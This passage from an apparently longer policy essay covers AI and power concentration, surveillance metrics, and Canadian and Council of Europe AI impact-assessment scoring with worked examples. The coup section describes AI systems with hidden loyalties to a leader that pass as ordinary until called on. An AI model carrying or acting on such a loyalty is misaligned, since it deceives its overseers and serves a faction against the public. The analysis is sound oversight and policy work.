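Cutting the number of analysts from 50,000 to 50 also removes 49,950 people who might have refused, leaked or worked slowly. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, and a larger number of informers, for a population of about 16 million. At 50 analysts per million people, about 800 could check the files a model flagged from that population. The comparison is rough because the secret police did much more than read files, but a government could find 800 loyal people more easily than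 91,000.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend this argument to the seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can withhold their cooperation. In August 1991, for example, an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need so many people's consent. The paper describes three dangers:

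- Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, which would then pass for an ordinary one until its owner called on it.
- A small group could have sole access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone able to oppose it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules against AI helping with a coup, to audit systems for hidden loyalties, and to share access so that no group has a monopoly. They would include some of these rules in the terms on which developers supply governments. An "all lawful uses" clause leaves little room for such rules. In principle it still forbids a coup, which is illegal, but it doesn't forbid lawful steps that might prepare for one, such as using purchased data to compile files on judges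 and opposition politicians.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. On this view, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, buy, create, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and voting or consumer choice may not make up for it. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, a state that collects most of its revenue from AI companies can listen more to those companies and less to citizens. Bales similarly describes systemic harms that come from many agents at once, with no single event to mark them, so a rule based on incidents misses them.

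One reply is that people can keep power without being needed. Retired people do no paid work, yet governments protect their pensions because retirees vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live under institutions run by people who still work and expect to retire. If nobody's labour mattered, people would have only their votes to protect them, and a government that no longer depended on soldiers or taxpayers might find elections easier to ignore. I think history gives little guidance here, since no large state has ever been able to do without most of its people.

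Another reply is that change will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations take decades to absorb a powerful technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which gives societies time to adapt. The Pentagon is a difficult case for this view, because it had Claude on classified networks within about two years of the first commercial version and then rewrote its contracts to remove limits on use. But they could fairly respond that the army has only been supplied with a model, which is much easier than replacing the army.

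Opponents of a coup, such as rival agencies, courts and foreign governments, could also use AI to detect a plot. Models from several competing companies would be harder to turn towards one purpose. This is a good reason to want several suppliers, though it helps less if the government can blacklist any that set conditions. But a model that can refuse orders as improper also holds power, and it could wrongly refuse a lawful order in an emergency.

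### What 272 experts expected

The best available measure of how seriously specialists take these risks comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's reasons and can then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds on 24 AI risks. They divided their expectations for the next five years among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, which included:

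| Level | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

A risk could also reach the top level through "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", even if it killed no one and cost no money. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no equivalent criterion. The experts rated the centralisation of power almost as highly on this scale as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, which frontier laws do cover.

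| | Power centralisation | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, out of 5 | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing more is done | 18.0% | 21.0% |
| Chance with practical, cost-effective precautions | 11% | 12% |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 23.5% | 26.8% |

The 18% covers more than dictatorship, because the study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and an expert could have reached the top level by imagining a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, since authoritarian lock-in might be as bad as 100 million deaths. They describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not tested forecasts. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, so they may have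 inflated their estimates generally. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable, because the same inflation would probably affect both.

The 24 risks came from an earlier catalogue that lists the loss of human agency separately from overreliance on AI. Even with precautions in place, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Overreliance ranked 20th for severity but 8th among the experts' top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect harms their severity scale doesn't fully capture, although risks outside an expert's own field may just seem more vivid.

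The experts thought that AI developers and governments had the greatest responsibility to act on most risks. In the surveillance dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon were on opposing sides, and mass surveillance would increase the government's power.

### What an overseer could watch before anyone is hurt

To check whether a model is shifting power towards an agency, a congressional committee or an inspector general could most simply request the number of people the agency monitors for each employee involved. In the estimate above, this figure rises from 20 to 20,000 before the agency has arrested anyone. The committee could follow Bankston and Soltani and require a fresh legal review whenever the figure rises tenfold or the cost per person falls to a tenth.

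On its own, the figure would raise too many false alarms. A tax office also handles millions of people with few staff, and most of those people are better off for it. An agency could also improve its score by hiring reviewers who approve everything. So the committee would also need to know what the employees can stop and how many data sources the system combines. A tax office that uses only tax returns has much less power over people than one that also buys their location history.

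Counts of searches are another possibility. US intelligence agencies already publish how often they search communications collected under a foreign surveillance law for information about Americans. The FBI's total fell from about three million to about 120,000 from one year to the next after it changed its systems and rules, so the number responds to controls. However, these counts don't cover records that agencies buy. They may also become meaningless once a model reads everything continuously, because an agency might report that as a single search.

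Changes to contracts are easier to observe than how an agency uses a model. The Pentagon revealed no secrets when it announced that it wanted "any lawful use" in every AI contract, but outsiders could see which limits it meant to remove months before anyone could have learned how it used the models. A law could require agencies to report to Congress whenever they remove a restriction on surveillance from a contract. These reports would show what an agency is allowed to do, though not what it does. Anthropic couldn't have provided that information either, because it couldn't see the military's requests.

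To test for the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, an inspector with security clearance could submit an improper request, such as one for a list of everyone who attended a lawful protest and their closest contacts. The inspector would record how many people had to approve the request, whether any of them refused, whether the model refused, and how long it took before someone outside the agency found out. Repeating the test every year would show whether the number of people able to stop such a request was falling. The inspector would have to keep the timing secret and disguise the request well enough that neither the officials nor the model recognised it as a test.

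## Canada and the Council of Europe: grading harm to rights by severity

Canada's federal government sorts its AI systems into four levels, with duties that increase with the level, whereas most of the rules described so far put a system either inside a strict category or outside it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has published a method for rating how badly an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under both schemes, a system can get a high rating without injuring anyone.

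### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. The government amended it in 2025, and according to *SCITUS* (2026), existing systems had to comply by 24 June 2026.

The directive applies to technology that makes, or helps an official make, an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers about 97 institutions and includes decisions about federal employees. The technology doesn't have to be AI. A program that only does arithmetic or applies a clear legal rule is exempt, but one that relies on criteria somebody chose by judgement is not, so a simple productivity formula with a cut-off picked by a manager would probably count. A score counts even if an officer makes the final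 decision, whereas the US Department of Homeland Security usually cited an officer's final say as its reason for declaring its own tools not high-impact. The directive doesn't cover the tax agency or national security systems.

A department has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using a system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

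| Section | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including whom it serves | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm, including whether anyone can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on rights, autonomy, health, income and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation measures such as consultation, checks on data quality and ways to appeal. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.

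*final percentage = risk score × (0.85 or 1) ÷ 169*

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department that scores 61 points for its safeguards gets no deduction, while a score of 62 qualifies it for the full deduction.

Two other features of the scoring are harder to defend. Under the instructions, officials who don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. So on a risk question, a department that never looked for a problem gets a lower score than one that looked and found it. The points also depend more on data than on what happens to people. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%. That would put it in Level II, for "moderate" impact, even if the harm is permanent.

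### Four levels and their duties

The levels below combine the current score bands with the descriptions and duties in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments.

| Level | Score | Likely impact | Who makes the final decision | Outside experts | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | Software may | None | Assistant deputy minister |
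| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | Software may | At least one | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | A human | At least one | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A human | At least two | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, the draft requires departments to tell people about the system. From Level II upwards, departments must also explain to anyone refused a benefit or service how the system reached its output and how officers used it. Staff training becomes more technical at Level III.

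Canada's draft describes impacts on "equality, dignity, privacy, and autonomy" as well as on health and economic interests. The US government dropped autonomy from its own definition in 2025. None of the draft's severity levels requires a death or an injury.

Canada's attempt to regulate private companies was much narrower. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a bill introduced in 2022, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. It defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. It covered discrimination separately, as biased output.

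Critics, including the law professor Teresa Scassa, objected that AIDA's definition of harm covered individuals but left out groups and communities. Suppose an employer's monitoring makes it too risky for workers to organise a union. The workers lose bargaining power as a group, though perhaps none of them could prove a psychological injury or say how much more they would have earned. AIDA's list of harms was longer than California's, but it probably would not have covered this loss.

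### HUDERIA's four ratings

The Council of Europe's method goes by the name HUDERIA, and companies as well as governments can use it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is guidance with no legal force. Its member states approved the method in February 2025 and a set of supporting checklists a year later. Assessors list the harms a system might do to rights, democracy or the rule of law, and rate each on four variables:

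- Scale is how serious the harm would be, including for the people most vulnerable to it.
- Scope is how many people it would affect and for how long. Assessors also consider effects that accumulate, or that arise when several systems do similar things.
- Reversibility is how far the people affected could return to their earlier situation, and how much effort that would take.
- Probability is how likely the harm is.

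The first three make up severity. A team can end the process early for systems with insignificant or unlikely effects. For the others, it may consult the people affected, study the harms in more detail, and plan safeguards and remedies. It should also consider whether AI is the right tool, and may conclude that nobody should build the system.

HUDERIA deals well with small losses that add up. The Council suggests that any formula for combining the ratings take account of minor effects on many people as well as grave effects on a few. If software takes five minutes of rest from each of 10,000 workers, the scale is low but the scope is high, and an assessor can record both.

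However, HUDERIA gives no numerical ranges for "many people" or "likely", and no fixed way to combine the four ratings. National authorities or project teams can choose a formula, a matrix or a written judgement.

### Scoring 20,000 employees every minute

Suppose a private company uses software to score each of its 20,000 employees every minute of an eight-hour shift, producing 9.6 million scores per shift. When a score falls below a cut-off, the software sends a warning without a manager's approval. Warnings stay on file, and several can lead to dismissal. Canada's directive doesn't bind private employers, but the government publishes the questionnaire under an open licence, so the company could use it to score the software.

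The official tool adds up points question by question. The section totals here are invented, but each is plausible for this software.

| Section | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 of 22 | It affects many people who can't easily refuse it |
| System | 9 of 17 | An outside supplier built it, and it acts by itself |
| Algorithm | 10 of 15 | Managers can't fully explain a score |
| Type of decision | 2 of 8 | It deals only with employment |
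| Impact | 34 of 52 | It affects privacy, autonomy and income for as long as the job lasts |
| Data | 27 of 55 | It collects personal data constantly, but from one kind of device |
| Total | 94 of 169 | 56%, so Level III |

The company has 60 of the 77 mitigation points (78%), which earns no deduction. At Level III a human has to make the final decision, so the company would have to stop sending automatic warnings.

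Suppose the company now lets workers challenge a warning, which changes one answer and adds two points. The mitigation score rises to 62, just over 80% of the maximum, and the risk score falls from 94 to 79.9. That is 47% of the maximum, or Level II, where software may make decisions without direct human involvement, so the automatic warnings can resume. The right to appeal has in effect replaced the human decision, although a worker who fears dismissal may not dare to use it.

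For HUDERIA, take one harm, an unfair warning that counts against a worker for years. Its probability depends heavily on the unit. If the software wrongly sends a warning after one score in 100,000, an error sounds rare. But each worker receives 480 scores a shift, or 110,400 in a year of 230 shifts. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unfair warning in a year is:

*1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^110,400 ≈ 67%*

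An assessor who considers a single score could rate the probability 1 on a four-point scale, while one who considers a worker's year could rate it 4. The year is the better unit, because it is the worker who suffers the harm. On this invented scale, where 4 is worst, the ratings might be:

| Variable | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 2 | One warning rarely costs anyone a job |
| Scope | 4 | It can happen to any of 20,000 people, on every shift |
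| Reversibility | 3 | Warnings stay on file and affect promotion |
| Probability | 4 | Most workers will get one within a year |

Suppose the appeal process deletes unfair warnings within a day, so that reversibility improves from 3 to 1. The effect on the result depends on how the assessor combines the ratings:

| Method | Before the appeal process | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three severity ratings × probability | 12 of 16 | 9.3 of 16 |
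| Highest severity rating × probability | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| All four ratings multiplied | 96 of 256 | 32 of 256 |

Taking the highest rating leaves the risk at the maximum, while multiplying all four ratings cuts it by two-thirds. A company that could choose its method after seeing these results would have an obvious reason to multiply, so whoever adopts HUDERIA as a threshold should set the method beforehand.

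HUDERIA has an advantage over a single total because assessors rate each harm separately. They could add an entry for workers who skip breaks because they fear a warning. This harm is highly probable even if the software never makes a mistake, and the appeal process does little to prevent it. HUDERIA can also cover unused power if the assessor rates people's caution as a harm in itself. If the assessor lists only what the employer might do with the scores, those harms get a low probability when the employer seems unlikely to act, as happened with the kindly master.

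### What departments have published

Canadian departments score their own systems and publish the point totals, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but can't tell whether another official would have given the same answers. For example, the Government of Canada published an assessment of a tool that finds employment insurance claims where a recalculation would change nothing. The tool received a risk score of 30, which put it at Level I. The questionnaire then in use had a maximum of 126, so the score was 24%, only a few points below Level II.

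Many of the answers in Canada's assessments are matters of opinion. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticizes the assessment of a Canadian tool that reads employee reviews because officials had to answer yes or no to questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" without room to elaborate. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in the assessment of a tool that sorts visa applications. The questionnaire consists mostly of predefined prompts, many of which allow only a yes or no or a point on a scale.

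They compared this assessment with what visa applicants wrote on Reddit. Applicants described long, unexplained waits that disrupted their plans and families. The assessment captured delay poorly because the form's questions about duration concern the effects of a decision, and these applicants were still waiting for one. People who post about their visas may have had worse experiences than most, so the posts are evidence that the form can miss this harm, but not of how common the harm is.

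Nobody appears to have published a study of how often separate assessors give the same system the same Canadian level or HUDERIA ratings. The nearest evidence is *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study in which students tried Canada's form and two others. It examined how useful the forms were and how they affected students' views of risk, but not whether two teams would agree.

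Agreement between assessors matters a great deal when a score is near the boundary between two levels. In the worked example, an assessor who gave ten fewer points across all 65 questions would reach a total of 84, just under 50%, and the software would again be at Level II. The government could measure agreement cheaply by giving the same file to 20 trained assessors from different departments and publishing how many reached each level. If they often disagreed, it could rewrite the questions that caused the disagreement.

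An outside expert may catch a bad answer in the assessment, since the 2025 changes were meant to have reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system. Reviewers can come from universities or labour unions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. But the department chooses its own reviewer, and Level I systems don't need one, so if a department wrongly scores a system at Level I, nobody outside the department has to review that score.

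Evidence from similar assessments isn't encouraging. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found inconsistent risk ratings in the privacy assessments it examined from employers. Many employers had left the risk section empty or identified no risks, and most of the assessments with gaps in that section had been signed off anyway.

### Missing and late assessments

Some Canadian assessments never reach the public. Only 18 had been published by early 2024, five years after the directive took effect, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal, but only some are. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, written by staff for an earlier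 round of changes, had already listed the timing of publication as a problem with the directive.

Canada's public register of government AI doesn't record whether a system needs an assessment, so outsiders can't calculate how many required assessments are missing. The government launched the register in November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems on it, from 42 institutions. Dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would be unfair, because many of these systems only translate or summarise documents, and 44% were still in development.

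The 2024 draft would have the Treasury Board Secretariat publish a yearly summary of departments' reports. That summary could list every system in use that needs an assessment, its level, and the date the department published the assessment, which would make late filings easy to count.

HUDERIA has even less of a track record. While the Council was still planning it, two research groups, ECNL and Data & Society, warned that a workable method would need extensive development and testing. The Council has since done much of the development, but no independent evaluation seems to exist.

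### How aviation and workplace safety set limits

Older industries often start from an accident rate that society already tolerates. Aircraft regulators require that any single system failure capable of destroying an airliner be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. They reached this number from the record of earlier aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours, a tenth of them caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the allowance among them:

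*1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000*

Less severe failures may happen more often. "Hazardous" ones, which might kill a few people on board, are limited to about one in 10 million hours.

The employee software could have a similar limit. If a regulator allowed one unfair warning a year per 1,000 workers, and each worker receives 110,400 scores a year, the software could get only about one score in 110 million wrong. The error rate in the example is roughly 1,100 times too high. An inspector could check compliance by sampling warnings and finding out what the workers had been doing. The one-in-1,000 limit would still be a political choice, because nobody has a long record of unfair warnings to base it on, like the one aviation had for crashes.

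This method works for malfunctions. It doesn't help with workers who skip breaks because the software is accurate, since nothing has failed.

Britain's approach to industrial safety applies better to that problem. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 is generally intolerable for workers, and that a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the employer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

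That duty doesn't depend on a precise measure of harm. A regulator could ask the employer to show why it needs a score every minute rather than every day. If daily scores would work almost as well, the employer would have to switch, even if nobody could say how much autonomy the workers regained. The weakness is that officials would have to judge what is proportionate while knowing far less than employers about the costs.

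### Models with no fixed use

Canada's questionnaire is written for officials who know which decision a system will support and who will be subject to it. The developer of a general-purpose model knows neither. A developer who followed the instruction for unknown answers would choose the lowest options on impact and type of decision, which together account for 60 of the 169 points. Assuming those options score zero, even the worst possible answers to every other question would total 109 points, or 64%, so no general-purpose model could reach Level IV, however dangerous it was.

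According to the scope guide, a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer falls under the directive, while one that directs the public to government websites doesn't, even though both could run on the same model. An older system can also come under the directive if it affects different people or is used for a different service. That trigger is sensible for a department's own tool but harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because customers find new uses for it every day.

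The questions about explanations, testing and data carry over, because a developer can answer them before it has any customers. Outside review and approval by someone more senior as the risk rises also carry over. Notices, individual explanations and appeals depend on a particular decision, so the organisation using the model has to provide them.

HUDERIA needs less adjustment, because its assessors consider misuse, uses beyond the intended purpose and combinations with other systems. A developer could rate a set of plausible uses separately, such as scoring employees, advising people about relationships and reading intercepted messages. It should then apply the safeguards that the worst use requires, since averaging the ratings would let many harmless uses hide a dangerous one. The developer would still choose the list, so a regulator would need the power to add to it.

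The developer could only guess at scope and probability until the model was in use, and would have to revise those guesses as it learned who was using it and how. Reversibility is easier to judge early. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw a feature within hours, although that won't erase files a customer has already compiled. If it publishes the model's weights, it can't recall the copies people download. An assessor can therefore give publication the worst reversibility rating before release, without knowing how anyone will use the model.
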